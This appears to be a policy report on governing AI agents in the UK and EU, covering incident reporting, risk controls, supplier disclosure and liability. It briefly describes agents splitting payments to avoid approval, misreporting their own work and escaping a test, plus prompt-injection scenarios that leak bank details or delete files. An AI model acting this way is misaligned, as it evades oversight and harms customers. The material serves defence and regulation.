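Peers also proposed regulating AI developers directly, through AISI standards backed by powers of inspection and enforcement. The summer's incidents are a good argument for this, since they all began with an organisation testing models rather than with an operator of an essential service. A regime that reaches developers mainly through their customers could miss a dangerous test of a model nobody has bought yet. But AISI would be judging others on the kind of failure it had just had itself, and developers might share less with an institute that could penalise them.

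The government accepted neither proposal. In September it thought that existing controls, properly applied, would have prevented the incidents, and planned to look first at guidance, the Cyber Assessment Framework and the future code of practice. By October its position had moved. Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks, and in the Cabinet Office announcement he urged them not to release systems they could not adequately control. The agent clause falls between these positions. It has more legal force than guidance but does not create a general licensing or safety regime for developers.

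### Who has to report what, and how soon?

The table lists the main reporting duties. Each deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the event, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The model's developer, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
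| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider, to the market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | The manufacturer, to a national incident response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or for incidents a month after the details |
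| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | The essential or important entity, to a national response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month after the details |
| DORA | A major technology incident | The financial firm, to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; update 72 hours after the first notice, final report a month after the update |
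| GDPR, EU and UK | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The controller, to the data protection authority | 72 hours |
| UK Bill, as introduced | An incident with a significant actual or likely impact on a regulated service | The regulated organisation, to its regulator and the NCSC | First notice in 24 hours, full notice in 72 |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report these incidents, in Article 73, will matter in practice only once the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The CRA's reporting duties already apply, even to products sold before those duties took effect.

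### One leak, several deadlines

Suppose a large electricity supplier in Milan uses an agent to answer customers' emails. A vendor built the agent on another company's model, and the supplier runs it on its own computers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an employee discovers that the agent has sent a stranger the names and bank details of 12,000 customers. The agent had followed an instruction that a fraudster hid in an email.

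The supplier is the controller of this data, so it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the data protection authority. It will probably also have to tell the customers without undue delay, because criminals could use the bank details. The leak could cause the customers considerable damage, so the supplier should also treat it as a significant incident under NIS2. The first NIS2 warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

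The CRA duty falls on the vendor. It probably has to report the exploited weakness in its product, but the 24 hours for its first warning start only when it learns of the attack. If the supplier tells the vendor at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the warning is due at 3 p.m. on Thursday. Meanwhile, the same attack might work on the vendor's other customers. The supplier's contract with the vendor should therefore require each company to tell the other about incidents within hours.

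Article 73 doesn't apply because an agent that answers customers' emails is not high-risk. Article 55 might apply to the model's developer, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But the breach may be hard to link to the model, and the developer may never hear about it.

DORA covers banks but not electricity suppliers. If a bank had leaked the same data and classified the incident as major at noon on Monday, it would have had to notify its supervisor by 4 p.m. For banks, DORA's reporting rules replace those in NIS2, but the duty to notify the data protection authority remains.

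A supplier in Manchester would have 72 hours to notify the ICO of the leak. Under the Bill, if the leak had a significant impact on its service, the supplier would also have to send a first notice to its own regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours. The NIS Regulations currently allow 72 hours.

Suppose instead that nobody attacked the agent in Milan and it attached the wrong file by mistake. The data protection deadline would be the same, because accidental disclosure is also a breach. NIS2 could still apply, since it covers errors as well as attacks. It is less clear whether the vendor would have to report the incident. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, so the vendor would have to report only if the mistake amounted to a severe incident affecting the product's security.

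All these authorities may therefore receive reports from different companies that each know only part of what happened. The supplier knows whose data leaked, the vendor knows which tool the agent used, and the developer can study why the model followed the instructions in the email. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed creating a single portal for reports under several of these laws and extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that became law in July.

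### What nobody has to report

Several kinds of event fall outside all these duties:

- **Ordinary losses.** If the wholesaler pays a forged invoice for £1,840, no law in the table requires the wholesaler to report it. The vendor might have to report an exploited weakness under the CRA, but only if it sells the agent in the EU as an installed product and learns of the fraud.
- **Misconduct without a breach.** An agent that splits payments to avoid approval, or misreports its own work, may not compromise any data or service.
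- **Tests of unreleased models.** A developer can argue that the AI Act does not yet apply to such a test. If the agent breaks into another company, the GDPR and NIS2 put the reporting duty on the victim, which may know less about the agent than the developer does.
- **Events nobody notices.** Most of the deadlines start with awareness, so a company that keeps poor logs may never have one to meet. This gives careless companies an advantage over those that monitor their agents well.

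AISI, for example, was not selling a product or running a regulated essential service when its agent caused an incident, and it found no real-world harm. It told GitHub, where the agent had acted. It also contacted others affected and published its findings. A private testing company in the same position could probably have told no one.

The reporting duties also largely exclude near misses. NIS2 and the CRA allow voluntary reports of them, and a NIS2 entity must report some incidents that could have caused severe disruption but did not. An attack that a company prevents altogether normally counts only as a near miss. If the Milan supplier's email system had blocked the agent's message, no customer data would have leaked and the supplier would probably not have had to tell anyone, although the same instruction might have worked elsewhere.

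Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, tried to narrow this gap in the UK Bill in February 2026, as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Under his amendment, a type of AI failure new to that sector would have counted towards whether an incident should be reported, even if someone had prevented the damage. In October, ministers were still considering how to identify and report near misses.

Limiting reports to new types of failure would help to keep the numbers manageable. If 2,000 regulated organisations each had agents whose controls blocked five unusual actions a week, reporting all of them would produce 10,000 reports a week, and regulators would learn nothing from most of them. However, a company can't easily tell what is new to its sector unless somebody shares earlier reports. A regulator could publish short anonymous descriptions of known failures, much as AISI published its own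 findings, and ask companies to report anything that does not match them.

### Plans for a government response

The UK government is also preparing to respond to serious incidents itself. In September Narayan announced £115 million under the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build an "agentic AI incident response capability". The announcement did not give a separate figure for each.

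By October the Cabinet Office was working on the plans with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The plans are meant to help the government quickly find out what has gone wrong, contain the risk and support those affected. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are used to, and that dealing with one will take new expertise. Narayan described this work as first steps and gave no date for a working service.

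The United States has published more practical advice. In October, three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). British companies can use these practices alongside the NCSC's advice on stopping an agent while they wait for the government's plans.

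A response team would first have to find out who can stop the agent. AISI could end its own tests within an hour because it controlled the machines they ran on. If a faulty update affected an agent at a thousand companies, the team would probably need the vendor to withdraw the update or the model's developer to cut off access, and it would need contacts at both who can be reached at night. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, no developer may be able to switch it off. Each company would then have to stop its own copy, and the government could do little more than warn companies quickly and tell them how to do it.

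## How are companies changing their risk frameworks for agents?

Companies that use agents are adding steps to their existing risk management. They list their agents, give each one an owner and a limited identity, decide how much it may do alone, and prepare to stop it. The NCSC and its partners recommend many of the same measures, but each company has to turn them into jobs, limits and budgets. Most of the published examples come from companies in Asia and the United States, and no study appears to have shown that the new steps reduce incidents.

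### What ordinary risk management assumes

A large company normally keeps a register of its risks. Managers score each risk by likelihood and impact, choose controls, name an owner and review the entry every quarter or year.

This suits conventional software. A program that passed its tests in March will normally work the same way in June unless someone installs a new version. Its users are employees whose access depends on their jobs, and the company closes their accounts when they leave. Employees also make mistakes one at a time, so a periodic review will often find a problem before it does much damage.

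An agent's behaviour can vary from run to run and change with its model or memory. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that most login systems are designed for a single person with fixed permissions. An agent may instead act for several people with different permissions, or create further agents and pass work to them. An agent that makes payments can also empty an account before the risk committee next meets.

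Companies can still score risk by likelihood and impact, as IMDA does, but with added questions about agents. Impact depends on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood depends on how freely it plans its own work, how much outside text it reads and whether another company runs it.

### The control process, from inventory to retirement

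A company first needs an inventory, because it can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company based in the US and Singapore, told IMDA that it had 26 agents running around the clock across almost all its functions. For each agent, the inventory should record its purpose, model, tools, data and permissions, and any other agents that rely on its output. If one central system issues every agent's identity, as IMDA recommends, an unlisted agent will have no credentials of its own. It could still run under an employee's login, so the company also has to look for agents that do this.

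Each agent then needs a named owner. At PwC Singapore, three linked agents draft sections of internal reports. The owner of that use decides whether it is appropriate and remains accountable for it, so the engineers can't approve their own system alone. The engineers maintain the system and watch for model changes, and a technology risk team advises on controls. Anyone who uses a draft must check it first.

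The owner then assigns an autonomy tier. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software that automates office work, scored every type of internal IT request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Dayos tier | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: password resets, access requests | 60% | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
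| 2: failed connections, accounting settings | 30% | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: security changes, live software releases | 10% | Nothing |

Dayos considers everything in tier 1 fully reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, since the company can withdraw access but can't recover data that someone has already copied. A fortnightly audit might also not catch the mistake until two weeks later.

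The drug company MSD sorts agents, rather than tasks, into five levels of agency. Agents at low levels get a light review, and those at higher levels go to the company's systems architects and, where appropriate, to testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

The fourth step is to give the agent a separate identity with limited permissions. IMDA suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, sets stricter limits on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The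 agent receives only reference numbers for employees, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal their salaries or bank details.

Testing before release should cover those permissions. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, by logging in as seven users with different access rights. The testers asked indirect questions about parts of the business that each user wasn't allowed to see. For example, a user from the property side might ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received, to detect leaks that a general test of the model would miss.

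A company that releases an agent gradually can limit the damage from anything its tests missed. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025. At first, staff could use the agents only on lower-risk systems, without connections to external tool servers. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its controls against attacks before extending access to other agencies.

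The company also has to decide when an agent needs a person's approval. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, may read files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, which reduces interruptions, but an attacker could exploit it. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers reject requests and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that people are approving everything or that the agent is working well.

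Dayos logs the agent's reasoning and a confidence score for each automated action. The log should also include the tool calls and their results, because the stated reasoning may not reflect why the agent acted. Terminal 3 records every step, including blocked actions, in a log designed to be tamper-proof.

Somebody then has to monitor the logs. IMDA advises deciding in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should pause the agent until a person has looked at it. A new model, a new tool or worse performance should also reopen the risk assessment. Reassessing risk when the agent changes, instead of on a fixed date, is probably the biggest departure from ordinary risk management.

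Companies also need to plan for shutdowns. IMDA recommends that the system refuse actions by default if the people who approve them can't be reached. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the ten voluntary US practices issued in October, recommends checking and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but say they may also apply to those that deploy them. A company that switches off an agent also needs employees who can still do the agent's work, and IMDA warns that they may lose the skill if agents take over the entry-level tasks people learn on.

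The last step is retirement, when the company should revoke the agent's credentials, disconnect its tools, deal with any personal data in its memory and check whether other agents still depend on it. Published examples of this step are hard to find, perhaps because most companies' agents are new.

### Why average loss is the wrong guide

Suppose an online retailer's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, worth £80 on average, and pays 0.5% of them by mistake. The expected loss is

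10,000 × 0.005 × £80 = £4,000 a month

If the mistakes are independent, the agent will usually make between 36 and 64 of them a month, which will cost roughly £2,900 to £5,100. A manager who saw only these figures could reasonably call the agent a small and predictable risk.

Now suppose an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it issue 60 refunds a minute at £200 each. In an hour the retailer would lose

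60 × 60 × £200 = £720,000

That is as much as 15 years of ordinary mistakes. Including the attack in the average doesn't help much. If one such hour happened every ten years, the average monthly loss would rise from £4,000 to £10,000, but 119 of the 120 months would cost about £4,000 and the other would cost £724,000. The retailer also has no good evidence for the ten-year figure, since agents like this haven't existed for ten years.

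A better guide is the most the agent could lose before someone or something stops it:

maximum loss = refunds per minute × value of each refund × minutes until it stops

The hijacked agent loses £12,000 a minute. To keep the loss below £50,000, an employee would have to notice the attack and stop it in about four minutes, even at 3 a.m. An hourly limit of £5,000 in the payment system would stop the attack after 25 refunds, in 25 seconds. The limit would hardly change the average loss in a normal year, because ordinary mistakes would still cost £4,000 a month.

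The retailer has to choose the limit carefully. Its genuine refunds total £800,000 a month. If the agent works day and night, that averages about £1,100 an hour, well below the limit. If it works only eight hours a day on 22 working days, the average is about £4,500 an hour, and the limit would delay genuine refunds at busy times.

Because an hourly limit resets, an attacker could take £5,000 an hour over an unattended 48-hour weekend, or £240,000 in total. Reaching the limit should therefore pause the agent and alert somebody, and the retailer should add a daily limit. An attacker could still take £1,000 an hour without ever reaching the hourly limit, and have £720,000 after 30 days. To catch that, the retailer would have to compare refunds with the goods customers had returned.

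### What the four main frameworks add

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from a software security non-profit, helps companies think of ways an agent could fail. Three of the ten risks concern hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities. Others include poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, failures that spread, and agents that go rogue. The list also includes a risk that a technical review could easily overlook, which is that an agent may explain a harmful action so confidently that a manager approves it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues connect most of the risks to real incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts could make an AI assistant leak data. They also introduce "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This adds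 to least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, because two agents with the same access to a payment system may differ in how freely they can decide when to use it.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, focuses more on organisation. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. A retailer could use them to decide who is responsible for the refund agent, work out whom it affects, test it and act on the results. The framework applies to all AI, so it doesn't cover how to give an agent an identity or stop a group of agents.

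NIST is filling in those details separately. The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued that work in October. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work, including clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users during an incident. A company that adopts NIST's framework today therefore gets a settled structure but only provisional advice on agents.

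The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes more detailed controls in its AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 areas. A company can turn these into a checklist for itself or its suppliers. The alliance has also published a method for modelling threats to systems with several agents, and a proposal for managing agents' identities. IMDA cites that proposal as one way to give agents permissions that change with the task.

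Singapore's framework is the most useful of the four for setting up the whole process because it combines recommendations with examples from named companies. Singapore launched it in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

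| Framework | Most useful for | What the refund agent's owner would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Listing possible attacks and failures | A way to decide which matter most |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Assigning responsibility and organising the work | Controls specific to agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance material | Detailed controls and threat modelling | A choice of which controls are worth the cost |
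| Singapore's framework | Running the process from design to monitoring | Evidence that the examples work elsewhere |

None of them could set the retailer's limit at £5,000, because the right figure depends on its sales, its working hours and how much it can afford to lose.

There is little public evidence of which UK and EU companies use these frameworks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that four American companies, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and GoDaddy, use or refer to OWASP's work on agents. OWASP's British links are mostly with researchers. Experts from the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the list, and OWASP is working with the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research to turn research into practical controls. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* makes the list part of an open-source governance framework for financial firms, but doesn't show which banks apply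 it. Some UK and EU companies probably use one or more of the four frameworks without saying so. A customer can ask a supplier which framework it follows, but should also ask to see the resulting controls.

### What suppliers disclose

Most companies will buy their agents, so suppliers hold much of the evidence they need. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It covered eight safety topics for each agent, including sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%).

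The gaps were largest for the enterprise platforms on which a company might build a refund agent, where 69 of 104 entries were empty. Across all types, the developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information on outside testing. Four agents, including one from the German company n8n, had no documented way for users to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, so the retailer might have to shut down customer service to stop the refunds.

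Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test the agents, so these figures don't show that the agents are unsafe. A developer may have results that it shows only to customers. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries are also nearly a year old, and some developers will have published more since.

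Another difficulty, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, is that no company has clear responsibility for an agent as a whole. Most of the agents run on models from a few large developers, and other companies add the software that turns those models into agents.

The retailer could ask the platform for test results on the version it is buying, a log of every tool call, separate keys for each agent, notice of model changes and a way to stop one agent without stopping the rest. If the platform can't provide these, IMDA suggests using another product or giving the agent a narrower job. MSD limits suppliers' agents by default, keeping them within the suppliers' own systems, because actions across several platforms may not have been fully tested. Similarly, the platform's agent could prepare refunds while the retailer's own software makes the payments.

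Questionnaires alone are weak evidence, because an agent may have written the answers. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, sells an agent that answers questions about security and compliance. The company reports that the agent cut the work on a questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a large financial institution in Hong Kong. During development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents, so Cyber Sierra added a system for selecting current ones. Buyers would get better evidence from the underlying test reports and a demonstration of the stop button.

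### What boards have to declare

Boards of listed companies in the UK now have another reason to ask about these controls. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, published by the Financial Reporting Council, a board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, the board should also declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that weren't and what the company is doing about them. Companies whose financial year matches the calendar year will publish their first declarations in 2027.

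The code is "comply or explain", so a company can depart from the provision if it explains why. The code doesn't apply to the private wholesaler with the invoice agent.

Each board decides which controls are material, though the Council's guidance mentions new technologies such as AI as a possible area. The refund agent shows why a board shouldn't decide from past losses. Mistakes costing £4,000 a month are trivial for a large retailer, but without the hourly limit, a hijacked agent could pay out £34.6 million over an unattended weekend if the account held enough money. The limit could therefore be a material control even if refunds have never reached it.

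The declaration covers a single day, but an agent can change after that. A test of the limit on 31 December wouldn't cover a payment tool added in January. The board should therefore ask for evidence from the whole year, such as tests after each major change and a record of when the limit stopped a payment. The provision doesn't require an outside auditor to check the declaration, so boards will rely heavily on internal audit. The OCC, a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI and agents. It includes internal audit, independent challenge and supplier risk, and British audit committees could use it as a checklist.

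### How many companies have these controls?

The best British evidence is the Bank of England and FCA survey. Nearly all the firms that answered its detailed questions had an AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. The questions covered AI in general, so the figures for agents could differ. Financial firms are also among the most closely supervised companies in the UK, so others probably have fewer controls.

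Surveys specifically about controls on agents tend to come from companies that sell them. SailPoint, which sells identity management software, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals worldwide. It found that 82% of their organisations used agents, while 44% had policies to secure them. In 80%, agents had done something unintended. SailPoint benefits from alarming answers, and "unintended" could mean anything from opening the wrong file to revealing a password.

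Larger surveys mostly measure adoption. Staufer and colleagues cite McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisation was at least experimenting with agents. It would be more useful to know how many of those companies had a complete list of their agents or had ever tried to shut one down, but no representative survey of UK or EU companies appears to have measured this.

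### Do the controls reduce incidents?

No published study appears to have compared incidents at similar companies with and without these controls, and the company examples don't show whether the controls reduce incidents. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees after its agent replaced an older system, but doesn't say how many wrong actions the agent took or how many its tiers prevented. The UK AI minister believes the NCSC's controls and comprehensive monitoring would have prevented the summer's incidents, but this is an informed judgement made afterwards about a few cases.

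IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Among those that reported a security incident involving AI, 97% lacked proper AI access controls. This figure does not show whether the controls prevent incidents unless it is compared with the share of organisations that lacked them but avoided such incidents. The controls would look very effective if that share was 50%, but would have made no measurable difference if it was also 97%.

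Even a proper comparison would be difficult. Careful companies may both adopt more controls and give their agents safer work, which would make the controls look more effective than they are. Companies with good monitoring also find incidents that others miss, which could make the controls look harmful.

Serious incidents may also be too rare for a survey of a few hundred companies to show whether the controls reduce them. Suppose 2% of companies without the controls have a serious incident each year, and the controls halve that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

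Companies could learn more from their own operations. A retailer with 40 regional teams could choose 20 at random to get a new approval screen first, then plant the same false refund requests in every team's queue and compare how many each group approved. False approvals would be far more common than serious incidents, so the retailer might have a useful answer within weeks. It needs a trial like this to find out whether its managers are really checking the refunds they approve, though not to know that a working hourly limit caps its losses.

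## Who bears the loss when an agent causes harm?

The loss usually falls first on the company that used the agent, and its contract with the supplier often lets it pass on only a small part. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive also lets private individuals claim against the agent's supplier or the model's developer without proving fault. The directive doesn't help businesses or cover lost money, and Great Britain has no equivalent for software.

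### One deletion and three companies

Suppose an online archive in Vilnius uses an agent to answer customers' emails. It bought the agent from a supplier, which built it on another company's model. The agent follows an instruction hidden in a message and deletes two folders, one with a retired teacher's family photographs and one with an architecture firm's drawings. The archive has no backup. The teacher pays a specialist €3,000 to recover half of the photographs, and the firm spends €40,000 on redrawing its plans.

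Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. The sender of the message may be impossible to trace. The table shows the main claims against the other three companies, and how those claims would differ if everyone were in Manchester.

| Claim | Vilnius | Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher against the archive | Contract or data protection law | Contract or data protection law |
| Teacher against the supplier or developer | The new directive, without proof of fault | Negligence, but difficult |
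| Architects against the archive | Contract, subject to its limits on liability | Contract, subject to its limits on liability |
| Architects against the supplier or developer | National rules on fault | Negligence, but difficult |
| Archive against the supplier | Contract, usually up to a cap | Contract, usually up to a cap |

The archive is the easiest party to hold liable because it has a contract with both customers and let an email agent delete folders without approval. The agent's autonomy does not excuse the archive.

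### What the new directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces 1985 rules written for physical goods. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. Software now counts as a product however the customer gets it, including through a browser. The directive therefore covers the browser-only agents that probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA).

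The supplier is the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer is the manufacturer of one component, the model. If both the agent and the model are defective, the teacher can claim the full amount from either company. A company that puts its own name on a product can also count as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about firms that sell agents under their own brand. The archive might also count as a manufacturer if it had presented the agent to customers as its own.

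A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider cyber security requirements, how the product learns after sale and how it works with other products. The supplier can't escape liability by warning customers that agents are unpredictable.

The teacher has a good argument that an agent is defective if it permanently deletes folders because of an email. The case against the developer is weaker. A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the developer can argue that every model is vulnerable to prompt injection and that the supplier should have required confirmation before a deletion.

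The directive also limits three defences that the supplier might try:

- **A criminal caused the damage.** An outsider's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective, for example because of a security weakness.
- **The defect appeared after the sale.** This defence fails if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary security update, that was within the manufacturer's control.
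- **Nobody could have known.** A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect was undiscoverable at the time, but prompt injection has been public knowledge for years.

### Help with evidence

The teacher still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but has no access to the agent's logs or test results. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose the evidence it holds. The court can also make the supplier present that evidence in a form she can understand, while protecting trade secrets.

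If the supplier doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The presumption for breaking a safety requirement will be more useful from December 2027, when the CRA's main security duties start.

If the case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, the teacher needs to show only that the agent was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

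### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The architecture firm therefore cannot claim.

The rules are stricter for data than for property. If the teacher used a laptop for both private tutoring and family photographs, damage to the laptop would be covered, but damage to files she used for both purposes would not be.

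She should be able to recover the €3,000. Any compensation for the permanently lost photographs depends on national law, because their value to her is mostly sentimental. If the archive had restored everything from a backup at no cost to her, she might have had no loss to claim.

The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination on their own. A wholesaler whose agent pays a forged invoice can't claim under it, and neither can a job applicant whom an agent rejects unfairly. A customer whose bank details leak has to rely on data protection law, which allows compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules.

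### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that day on. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction changed this to "after 8 December", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Agents that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification probably brings them under the new ones.

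In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. More countries have probably finished since, because several parliaments planned to vote in the autumn.

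Delay in writing the directive into national law matters because a directive doesn't normally give one private party a direct claim against another. If the archive and the teacher were in Madrid and Spain missed the deadline, the teacher might have to sue under the old Spanish law, though the court would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible.

National laws will also differ slightly. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable. Finnish and Swedish drafts may also make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions that apply in complex cases.

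### What the withdrawn directive leaves to national law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The architecture firm's claim against the supplier therefore depends on each country's rules on fault and proof. The withdrawn directive would have helped the firm only a little. The archive's agent isn't high-risk, so the firm would have had no special right to disclosure and would still have had to prove fault.

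Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring the proposal back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act is enough. But the AI Act is meant to prevent harm and doesn't give the architecture firm a right to compensation.

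Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a new act to cover testing and development as well. This would fill a gap, since manufacturers aren't liable under the new directive for products they have not put on the market or into service. A developer could use that defence if its unreleased agent escaped from a test and deleted the teacher's photographs.

### Contract and negligence in England

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement concludes that English law can deal with most AI harms through contract and negligence, without a special regime. It isn't binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements.

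If the archive were in Manchester, the teacher could sue it for failing to provide its service with reasonable care and skill. A business can't exclude that duty in a consumer contract. The court would probably ask whether the archive had tested the agent, limited its permissions and supervised it. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman expects courts to look at industry guidance when they set the standard of care, so failing to follow the NCSC's advice could count against the archive even though the advice is voluntary.

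Claims against the other two companies are harder because neither customer has a contract with them. According to the taskforce, someone who develops an AI tool for a narrow purpose may owe a duty of care to the people the tool affects. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test properly.

The type of loss is another obstacle. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that claims for economic harm generally require a "special relationship" in which one party has accepted responsibility to the other. English courts have tended not to treat data as tangible property, so they may class the lost drawings as a purely economic loss. The architecture firm would then generally have to show that the supplier had accepted responsibility to it, though the supplier had probably never heard of the firm.

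The malicious message makes the case even harder to decide. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for foreseeable harm from AI acting autonomously. But the taskforce thinks they are unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent the misuse when they should have.

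A hijacked agent fits both descriptions. The attack probably doesn't excuse a company whose job was to guard against it. In 1948 the Court of Appeal held a decorator liable for a theft after he left a customer's house unlocked. An archive that lets any email trigger a deletion has made a similar mistake.

### The 1987 Act and its reform

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable even when they are not at fault, but generally only for tangible products. It covers a smart fridge with a faulty AI system, but almost certainly not an agent supplied as software. Even if an agent counted as a product, the Act would not help the teacher, because it covers only death, injury and damage to private property.

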